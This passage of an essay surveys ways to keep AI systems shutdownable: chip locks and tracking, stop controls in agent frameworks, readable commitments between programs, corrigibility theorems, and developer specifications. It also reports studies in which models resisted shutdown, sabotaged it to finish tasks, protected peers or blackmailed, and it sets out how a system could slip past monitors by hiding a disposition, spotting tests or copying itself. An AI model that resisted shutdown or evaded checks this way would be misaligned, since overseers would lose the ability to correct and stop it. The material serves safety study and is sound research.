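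Tracking is the hardware measure closest to general use. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's tracking tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the Act cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the Act would only show where chips are and would not switch off any found in the wrong place. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

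Revealing interference is enough if the holder can still respond effectively. Suppose inspectors check a data centre's seals every 30 days and their governments need another 10 to act. A state that broke the seals would gain at most 40 days, so the others could still stop a forbidden training run that takes six months. But if an AI agent could disable its off-switch and copy itself elsewhere within an hour, its operators would discover the broken seal too late to stop it.

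The subject must also have something to lose once the holder knows. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement with verification alone could be stable if other states detected a breach soon enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent or less. They assume that racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and that winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the peace. A rough calculation gives nearly the same threshold. If peace is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking the agreement with a 75 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If the chance is slightly lower, keeping the agreement is the better choice.

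Where revealing interference is enough, it is often preferable to preventing it, because mistakes do less harm. A seal that breaks by accident requires an extra visit, but an enclosure that reacts to a false alarm may destroy a working chip. Verification alone also gives the holder no new means of coercion, so a suspicious subject can accept it more easily.

### Stop controls in agent software

Most operators will rely on the controls in their agent software long before they own a chip with an off-switch. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used frameworks for building agents, checking whether an action could still take effect after an operator had paused, rejected or cancelled it, or after its deadline had passed. None of the frameworks had controls that fully did what their names imply.

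Five of the six frameworks can ask for approval before an action, while the sixth asks for a person's views only afterwards. In the first five, another action from the same step could take effect while the operator was still deciding, so rejection came too late to prevent it. In every framework, at least one configuration let an action take effect after the software had reported that the run was cancelled. When tested on deadlines, three frameworks let an action through after reporting that time was up, and one reported this only once the action had finished. The other two passed, which suggests that designers can avoid the fault.

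Khan ran these tests without an AI model, so the failures came from the software, not from a disobedient agent. He then connected live models to unmodified frameworks, and 215 of 1,200 runs produced an action during a pause, but he had written the tasks himself. On a public benchmark with more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not occur. Khan did not estimate how often it occurs in commercial use.

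Khan's repair puts the control outside the framework. Every action that affects the outside world must pass through a separate gate. The gate holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, discards it if rejected, and lets nothing through after a cancellation. It blocked every violation he had measured, in all six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if every such action goes through it, and Khan does not claim that it would contain a malicious tool. Developers can already install it, so it is much further along than the hardware proposals.

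*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compares asking an agent to stop with stopping it externally. Agents based on six models received a halt signal mid-task. They stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of which came from a single model, Gemini, which suggests that an operator can rely very little on asking. When the surrounding software ended the task as soon as the signal appeared, it stopped all 120. That result follows from the design and is little evidence of how well an external stop would work on a hostile agent, since the test covered cooperative agents inside software that the operator controlled.

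Even an external stop can be incomplete. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a stop has to reach: tools already running, requests still waiting for approval, helper agents, later calls to the model and the program's own exit. Testing the stop only on an idle agent shows very little about whether it works. The paper recommends pressing stop at each phase of a task, and repeating the test thirty times in the phases where timing matters most.

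### Stronger subjects, attacks on the switch and copies

A lock's strength depends on how well its designers understand what the subject can do, and a more capable subject may find a weakness they missed. Petrie designed his security blocks to withstand a secret billion-dollar project and, more ambitiously, a hostile state, but nobody can test them against an AI system that does not exist yet. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

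Adding more locks helps less than it seems to. If six locks each failed 30 per cent of the time, independently, all six would fail together less than once in a thousand attempts. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable adversary would try to make them fail together, by deceiving or coercing the people who give the orders, or by feeding them false reports so that nobody sees a reason to act. Each lock therefore needs to depend on different people and different sources of information.

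The way engineers build the locks can also introduce a shared weakness. Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems write the verification software and having other AI systems use at least as much computing power to check it. This would save years of work. But models in the peer-preservation experiments protected one another from shutdown, so people would have to check the critical parts themselves or keep them simple enough to prove correct.

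A switch that can stop everything also attracts attackers. In Petrie's design, a thief with the authoriser's keys could license any chip indefinitely, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Extra backups protect against destruction but give a thief more places to steal the keys from. A 2-of-3 arrangement tolerates the theft or loss of any one key, but not of two. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so with ten batches, a single theft would expose only a tenth of the chips.

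The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, cites the Clipper chip as a warning. In the 1990s the American government promoted this encryption chip, which had built-in government access, and repeatedly said it was secure. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, but splitting the keys did not protect against a flaw elsewhere in the design. The case supports open designs and outside testing, both of which Petrie and colleagues propose, more than it supports having no switch at all.

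The hardest objection to answer is that copies of a model may run somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy could run in many more places than it could have been trained. Petrie and colleagues expect that some computing power will always remain outside any scheme based on special chips.

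The best answer is to encrypt the model's weights so that only approved chips can decrypt and run them, which makes a stolen copy useless on any other machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can already protect models this way, although full governance by chip is not yet available for most hardware. The developer has to encrypt the weights before the first usable copy gets out, because encrypting the original later won't stop a copy that is already running elsewhere.

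## Making the commitment readable to the other side

A lock restrains an AI system whatever the system intends, as long as the lock holds. The opposite approach is to let the company that controls the off-switch see what the system intends. If the company could read the rule a system will follow about its off-switch, it could refuse to run any system whose rule allowed interference. If running serves a system's goals, the system would then have a reason to adopt a rule against interference, provided that the rule it shows is the one it will follow.

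### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied this idea through the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players defect, as in Salib and Goldstein's game, and here each gets 1. Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

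Two economists described this solution in the 1980s, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a "program equilibrium". The two parties cooperate without a court or a second round, because if one changes its program, the other's action changes at once. That is attractive for an off-switch, since a successful breach may leave nobody able to punish it later.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others were trying to hurt it. Many of these outcomes are lopsided, so readable programs can hold the parties to unfair terms as well as fair ones. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

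Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two developers who wrote the same rule in slightly different words would each get 1 instead of 3.

### Rules that survive a change of wording

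A sturdier program bases its move on what the other program does. Oesterheld's "ε-grounded Fair Bot" cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. If ε is 0.05, two such programs simulate each other for 20 runs on average before one run cooperates outright, and every earlier run then copies it. A program that always defects gets 4 when the Fair Bot cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.15, whereas cooperating would get it 3. In general the defector averages 1 + 3ε, so cooperation is at least as good as long as ε is no more than two-thirds.

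Another kind of program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so it can prove the statement, and both programs cooperate. No opponent can exploit a program of this kind, because it never cooperates without proof that the opponent will too.

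Oesterheld shows that the simulating program and three proof-based ones all cooperate with one another with suitable settings, so two parties don't need to agree on a method. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) warns that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem because a party can run a program without understanding it.

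With three parties, simulation may never end. A Fair Bot that simulates both of the others, except for a 5% chance that it simulates neither, starts an average of 1.9 new simulations for each one it runs. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep each one simulates. An agreement between a developer, a regulator and a model would need something similar.

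### A rule for the off-switch

In the shutdown case, the subject cooperates by leaving the switch alone, and the holder cooperates by using it only under agreed conditions, such as a security breach or a job that has overrun. The subject's rule is "I leave the switch alone if you use it only under these conditions." The holder's rule is "I use it only under these conditions if you leave it alone, and otherwise I shut you down now." If each side can read the other's rule and the payoffs are those in the table, neither gains by changing its own rule.

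The subject's rule contains a threat, though, because a system that followed it would interfere if it concluded, perhaps mistakenly, that the holder's rule was unacceptable. Under a safer version, the system would read the holder's rule before accepting a job, openly decline if the conditions were unacceptable, and never interfere with the switch after accepting. This would leave the system unprotected against a holder who changed the rule partway through the job.

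The holder of the shutdown mechanism also has to be readable to the system, but a company has no source code to read. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts company bylaws and government constitutions as the same type of commitment device as software. A system can read bylaws more easily than people can read a neural network, but a board can amend them after the system has agreed not to interfere.

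### Four routes between AI systems

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems might make commitments that other AI systems believe. It barely discusses commitments to humans, but its four main methods might also work for a commitment not to interfere with an off-switch.

The first way to make a commitment readable is to use a transparent design. Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced systems with compact designs that a similar system could check. Systems that come out of large-scale training may instead be as opaque as brains. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judging one another, so they could be better at making themselves believed than AI systems trained differently from one another. A system made of separate modules would be easier to inspect, but it could use trustworthy modules for an untrustworthy purpose.

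The survey suggests that later systems might redesign themselves to be readable, because being believed would bring them more trade. Early systems would then be the worst at committing, even though holders have the most to gain from an agreement while they can still stop the system. Inspecting a readable design also wouldn't show what the system did before the redesign. It could schedule a script to restore it after a shutdown, forget the script, and then pass every inspection.

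The second route is an arbitrator, a far more capable system with no aims of its own that inspects the others and reports whether they intend to keep their promises. It would be expensive, and its capability would have to grow with theirs. Even a much more capable system might not understand the ones it inspects. Human brains have 86 billion neurons, yet researchers still mostly fail to understand a worm that has 302. A commenter objected that researchers may know only how the worm's neurons are connected and not how strong the connections are, which would make the comparison too pessimistic for AI models.

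AI systems of similar ability could build an arbitrator together and watch each other for attempts to bias it. If people built one with an AI system more capable than themselves, they would have to trust the arbitrator's reports about that system without being able to read either one, and the arbitrator would also need an off-switch.

A third possibility is to pass trust along a network. Suppose system A can check B because they share components, and B knows C from long experience. A and C can then verify an agreement through B. Similarly, an operator might rely on an old, well-tested model to vouch for a new one. But the links depend on how the systems happened to develop, and errors accumulate. If each link is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three is entirely right only 73 per cent of the time. Vouching would also be unreliable if models protect their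 peers from shutdown.

Finally, a party can hand the commitment to an automatic mechanism simple enough for anyone to understand. The survey's example is the system the Soviet Union presumably built to retaliate after a nuclear attack with little human involvement. Such mechanisms cannot represent complicated agreements, they respond badly to unforeseen events, and a clever party can get around them by manipulating their surroundings. The first weakness matters less for shutdown than for most agreements, because "this chip stops unless someone renews its permission" is a simple rule. Of the four routes, this one requires the least understanding from the holder, who has to understand the mechanism and its surroundings but not the subject's mind.

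### When the weaker party does the reading

If the subject is the more capable party, the holder has to read something cleverer than itself. The survey considers transparency especially implausible when the gap in ability is large. Duclaux and colleagues prove how much then goes wrong. Suppose a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. If both players can do this, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, as if nobody could read anything. (The theorem covers equilibria in which neither side chooses its program at random.)

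Their proof also applies when only one side can read the other. In any equilibrium, the side that can read takes whichever action is best for it given what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma it therefore defects, and the readable side can only protect itself by defecting too. A subject gains no credibility from reading its holder perfectly if the holder cannot read the subject.

Partial reading can be enough if the temptation is small. Suppose the holder examines a system before running it, correctly flags a fraction r of those that would interfere, wrongly flags a fraction f of those that would not, and defects against any system it flags. With the payoffs in the table, a system that would interfere expects 4 − 3r and one that would not expects 3 − 3f. Having the good rule is at least as rewarding if

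r − f ≥ 1/3

If interfering undetected is worth T instead of 4, and there are no false alarms, the condition becomes

r ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1)

The holder must catch 90 per cent of bad rules when T is 21 and 99 per cent when T is 201. A more powerful system is likely to gain more by interfering, so the holder has to read its rule more accurately just as the rule becomes harder to read.

The system may also know how the holder checks it for a disposition to interfere. Suppose there are 100 ways to build in such a disposition, and the holder's method detects 95 of them. A system that ended up with one at random would have a 95 per cent chance of being detected, but a system that knew the method could choose one of the five it misses. The holder can keep the method secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to test. Either way, accuracy figures from systems that were not trying to hide would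 overstate the protection.

### What looking inside a model can establish

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computation inside it. In principle, their methods could distinguish a model that leaves its switch alone out of indifference from one that does so because it has detected a test. This has yet to be done for program games. Duclaux and colleagues worked with programs a few lines long. They expect interpretability tools to help find the features of a large model's computation that would let others predict its behaviour, but leave this to future work.

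Even a successful explanation of this kind covers only the weights and inputs someone has examined. The survey notes that interpreting an agent's decisions does not by itself let anyone simulate or verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. A real shutdown order might reach a model after weeks of work, with a combination of long memory and messages from other agents that no researcher has tried. Further training also changes the weights. A published digital fingerprint of the weights would show that the same model is still running, but not that it has the same memory or tools.

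Running the model in staged shutdowns is the practical equivalent of a Fair Bot's simulation. Unlike the simulated program in the theory, a real model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters bad behaviour only if the system cannot distinguish real situations from tests. If a model never interferes in 10,000 tests, its operators can be 95 per cent confident that it would interfere in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar cases, but the tests give them no information about cases that the model recognises as different.

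One way around the opacity of neural networks is to have a model write its rule as a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play games by submitting programs that their opponents could read. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged, so a readable program can still be deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's policy. These interpreters make mistakes, and the calculation above shows how many a holder could tolerate.

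The written rule must also govern what the system does. A model can submit, in good faith, a ten-line program stating how it will treat its off-switch, but if it keeps its own access to the server, it can ignore the program. If the operators route every action through a gate that runs the program, the rule does bind the model, but the gate is then an external restraint whose conditions can be read.

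### Who else can read the rule

Readability can help AI systems work together against the holder. In their main experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs varying amounts of information about their opponents and let the more successful programs spread. Mutual cooperation stood for collusion between AI agents that should be checking each other. With one type of information and a requirement of 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed up to 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 per cent, every simulated population reached full cooperation.

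The exact threshold means little for real models, and some of the outcomes rest on an unproven mathematical assumption. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The link between transparency and cooperation still matters to a holder who uses AI monitors. A monitor from the same model family as the system it watches may already have a lot of information about how that system decides. The holder would want to read both while preventing them from reading each other.

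Readability can also make threats believable. Clifton observes that a driver in the game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it. But a country under close observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret. The survey adds that threats may be harder to make credible than offers, because verifying a commitment often takes work by both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Simple automatic mechanisms are the exception because they don't need the target's help.

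### Contracts that AI agents negotiated

Two parties can agree on readable terms and have something else enforce them, instead of reading each other. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with six language models released in 2025. Two players cross a board of sixteen squares, mostly red and blue, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who does not gets nothing. Each model had instructions to be selfish.

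In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then refuse when the time came. They broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. Wyse and colleagues compared this version, which had no contracts, with three in which the players could first negotiate one:

| | Both players reach the goal | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
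|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% |
| Payments for named squares, enforced by code | 79% | 89% |
| Payments for named squares, in ordinary language | 57% | 75% |
| Transfers of points at the finish, enforced by code | 62% | 78% |

An AI judge interpreted the ordinary-language contracts move by move, and only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved were errors. These contracts did worse than the coded ones because players who had them made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, which was often slightly too few. When players declined to trade, they cited the contract as the reason in 94 per cent of cases under the ordinary-language version and 74 per cent under the coded version.

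Coded contracts also protected players from unreliable partners. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 moved first against the smallest Qwen model and scored nothing without a contract, but averaged 54 points with coded payments for named squares.

None of the games includes a player that can be shut down or an off-switch that it could disable. The software transfers chips automatically, and a player who no longer has a promised chip scores zero. The players cannot attack that software, but a subject that interferes with its off-switch is attacking the enforcement mechanism. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how to write the terms of a shutdown agreement than to whether a powerful subject would keep it. They support using precise conditions that a machine can check, for events that the parties can foresee.

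On half the boards in these games, the players were unequal because only one could reach the goal alone. Coded payments raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player usually signed a contract anyway, but a stronger party that gains nothing from a contract has little reason to sign one.

When GPT-4.1 negotiated over points on these boards, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points if both players could see each other's position and 5.1 if neither could. The stronger player could demand more when it saw how much the weaker one depended on it. A holder that shows a stronger subject its own rules and circumstances, in exchange for seeing the subject's, may give the subject the same advantage.

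## Training an AI system to leave its shutdown alone

The rule an AI system follows is hard to read, especially when the system is more capable than the reader. The developer could instead try to change what the system wants, so that it has no reason to interfere with its shutdown. If the training worked, a system that ran a company's overnight jobs would leave the shutdown script alone even if it had full access to the script and nobody was watching.

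The developer carries out this training, so it is not a commitment by the system. Similarly, parents who raise a child to be honest make the child's later promises more credible, but the child has not yet promised anything. If a developer trains a model and a hospital runs it, the developer has made a commitment about the model, and the hospital needs a reason to believe the developer.

A trained disposition to accept shutdown has two advantages over a bond or a lock. It still works when the shutdown is permanent, because a system with this disposition needs no reward for complying. It also doesn't require whoever controls the shutdown mechanism to be stronger than the system, so it would still work if the balance of power shifted, as long as the disposition lasted. But nobody can observe a disposition directly, further training can remove it, and developers have to train it into each new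 model.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues, requires more of an agent than obeying an off-switch, and each requirement prevents a failure that the others would allow. The agent must not deceive its programmers, because it could then hide the reason for shutting it down. It must repair the switch if it breaks, because a broken switch can't shut it down. It must also keep its successors correctable, because it could otherwise pass its work to a program that nobody could stop.

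Soares and colleagues examined a method that compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. Suppose a system expects its work to be worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone stops it, and it puts the chance of a stop at 30 per cent. Its expected payoff is 7, so it gains by disabling the switch if the effort of doing so subtracts less than 3 from its payoff. If its designers add a reward of 10 for shutting down, it gets 10 either way and gains nothing by disabling the switch.

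A fixed reward stops working when the value of the work changes. If the night's jobs are worth only 6, the system does better by provoking its own shutdown, and if they are worth 15, it does better by preventing it. The reward therefore has to equal what the system currently expects to lose from being shut down.

Even exact compensation for the value lost in a shutdown makes the system plan as if nobody would ever press the button, because a plan worth V without a stop is then worth V with one too. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and saves its work as it goes, while another is worth 11 but corrupts a hospital's records if someone interrupts it. The system chooses the second plan even when a stop is 90 per cent likely.

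The system also has no reason to keep the switch working. If a cable comes loose and reconnecting it takes any effort, the system does better to leave it loose. If the system writes a helper program, it will leave out the off-switch whenever that saves work. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved similar results for a wider class of agents. In his setting, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These choices change only the probability that the button is pressed, not what happens afterwards.

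By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. Suppose the agent values running at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the chance of a press is 30 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The three choices then have expected values of 8.2, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent a press.

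This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. Suppose an agent is indifferent between stopping tonight with four jobs done and running until morning with ten done. If it prefers eleven jobs by morning to ten, it must also prefer running until morning with eleven to stopping tonight with four, so one extra job gives it a reason to prevent the stop. An agent that ranks every pair of outcomes and can tell good work from bad will rarely be indifferent.

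According to the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will sacrifice something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. In the example, preventing a press gains the agent 1.2. If that gain is ten steps away, an agent that values each step at 90 per cent of the one before will sacrifice up to about 0.42 for it, and one that values each step at 99 per cent will sacrifice up to about 1.09.

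The theorems are useful to designers because they show that an agent can avoid their conclusions only by violating at least one of their conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition where violating it would clearly help and a developer could clearly train a useful agent to do so.

Thorstad points out that the First Theorem assumes the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, only about what follows. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and would rather eat it, but whose preference changes when his owner asks him to drop it, so he does. An agent that minded tampering in itself, or whose preferences depended on what its holder had asked for, would fall outside the theorem. Its developer would still have to instil that attitude and check that the agent had it.

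### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the assumption that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes. A person may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. This is called a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, it persists when either option improves slightly.

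Thornley would train agents to have such a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would still have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it would have a reason to do good work for as long as it ran. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

Suppose a system can leave its switch alone or spend some of its time disabling it first:

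| | If it stops tonight | If it runs until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 jobs | 10 jobs |
| Disable the switch first | 3 jobs | 9 jobs |

Disabling the switch lowers the chance of a stop tonight from 50 per cent to 10. If the system is stopped, it completes 4 jobs with the switch left alone and 3 with it disabled. If it isn't stopped, it completes 10 with the switch left alone and 9 with it disabled. A system that maximises the expected number of jobs disables the switch, because that raises the expected number from 7 to 8.4. Thornley's agent ignores the change in the odds and compares the two choices separately for each case, stopped and not stopped. Leaving the switch alone yields one more job in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone.

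If disabling the switch took no effort, the two rows would be the same and the agent might disable it by chance. The proposal therefore requires tampering to take some time or effort. Even a lock that a capable system could easily pick would be enough, since picking it takes time.

An agent that ignores the odds of a shutdown will also plan badly for one. Suppose a cautious plan completes 5 jobs if the system stops tonight and 9 if it runs until morning, while an ambitious plan completes 2 or 14 respectively. If a stop tonight is 90 per cent likely, the cautious plan completes 5.4 jobs on average and the ambitious one 3.2. An agent that gives the two cases equal weight values the plans at 7 and 8 jobs, so it chooses the ambitious one. Thorstad objects more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse.

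The agent could also copy itself. If a trajectory's length counts only the agent's own running time, two trajectories can both end tonight even though a copy keeps working in one of them. The agent may prefer that one because more jobs get done, and nothing in the example above would stop it from making the copy. Developers would have to count the copies' running time too, or prevent copying in some other way.

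The first training results come from very simple agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to collect coins on small grids, where an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. The reward for collecting coins shrank each time the agent repeated a run length. If each repeat cut the reward by a tenth, two successful long runs would earn 1.9 in total, while one successful run of each length would earn 2. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between the lengths more or less at random. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues extended this work to language models.

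Choosing randomly between run lengths is evidence that an agent has no preference among them, but this evidence is weaker for a language model than for a small agent on a grid. A language model could learn that training rewards variety in run lengths and still act differently when a real operator is about to delete it.

### Shutdown before everything else

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also drops the assumption of complete preferences, but for the human instead of the AI system. Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other the next day. To the system, that person looks like an unreliable judge, and as in the Off-Switch Game, it has less reason to leave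 decisions to an overseer who makes mistakes. Developers could reduce this problem by letting people say that they can't choose.

Benavoli and colleagues then ask how much value a system must place on obeying a shutdown instruction. If obeying is worth 100, the system has reason to evade shutdown for a task worth 150. If obeying is worth 1,000, the same problem arises with any task worth more than 1,000. They conclude that the difference in value between obeying and evading must be infinite. The system would compare its options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match.

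This solves the problem within their model, but they accept that such a priority would be hard for a system to learn from examples of what people prefer. A strict priority could also stop a system from acting when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. If the system applied the priority to probabilities, it would choose a plan that achieved nothing over one that finished every job, even if the useless plan made it only one in a million more likely to obey some later order.

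### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers of current models describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and then train towards it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid a pause, retraining or shutdown. These limits apply even if someone has stolen the model, in which case Claude should stop helping and become passive, without resisting shutdown.

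Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives two main reasons for not resisting shutdown. Training is imprecise, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it, and oversight lets people find and correct the mistake. People also can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to tell justified resistance from unjustified resistance. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to be a system that people can reasonably trust on the evidence they have, even when Claude has better evidence and is right.

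That second reason addresses a weakness of the Off-Switch Game, which is that a helpful but confident system has an incentive to bypass a less reliable overseer. Anthropic does not want Claude's restraint to depend on how Claude rates its overseers, or on whether Claude accepts the reasons given for it.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a narrower approach, forbidding models to adopt goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself. The forbidden goals include self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating computing power. The Spec lists misaligned goals among the main risks it is meant to reduce, since a model might pursue the wrong objective because of faulty training or a misunderstanding.

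A model that isn't trying to preserve itself can still resist shutdown to finish its user's task. OpenAI's ranking of instructions should prevent this, because a stop order from someone with more authority than the user outranks the task. The model then has to identify who gave the order, and some of the tests below show how much its compliance depends on this.

Customers and regulators who want to hold a developer to its word can use these documents to judge when a model has departed from what the developer intended. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave.

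### The dispute over Palisade's tests

In 2025 the safety organisation Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

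Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with its task left the rate at 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over everything else. Most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt usually has more authority.

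Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that critics blamed ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives for the refusals. A team at Google DeepMind tested the first explanation. The resistance disappeared when the team told three models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

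The second finding is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, since a model with such a drive should resist most when it faces deletion. Palisade's post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes many cases in which a model admitted the sabotage and justified it as necessary to finish the task. But unclear orders are normal at work, and an engineer who has to stop a system in an emergency may not find the wording that works.

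The rates are also uncertain. In a small replication for the training organisation BlueDot, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000. The difference could be due to chance, because 100 runs leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies. One tested 16 models and included the blackmail case. The scenarios made a harmful act the only way to achieve the model's goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study looked for subtler behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources long before a shutdown.

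Training can also increase the behaviour it is meant to remove. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. However, these were answers to questionnaires, which may not predict how a model would act when facing shutdown.

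### Stopping a model partway through its work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to remove the ambiguity about who is giving the shutdown order. They took recorded sessions of software work, inserted a shutdown request at a chosen point and observed what a model did next. The request carried a digital signature, and the model could ask for a check that the request came from the trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real conversations with developers.

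The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 1.4 per cent of the tests based on real conversations. The failure rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified but 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of a good result in another.

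Biyani and colleagues had also run both benchmarks without a signature check. In a further test, again without one, they hid a stop request in files and query results that the model would read during its work. Stopping was then the wrong response, because anyone might have put the request there. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

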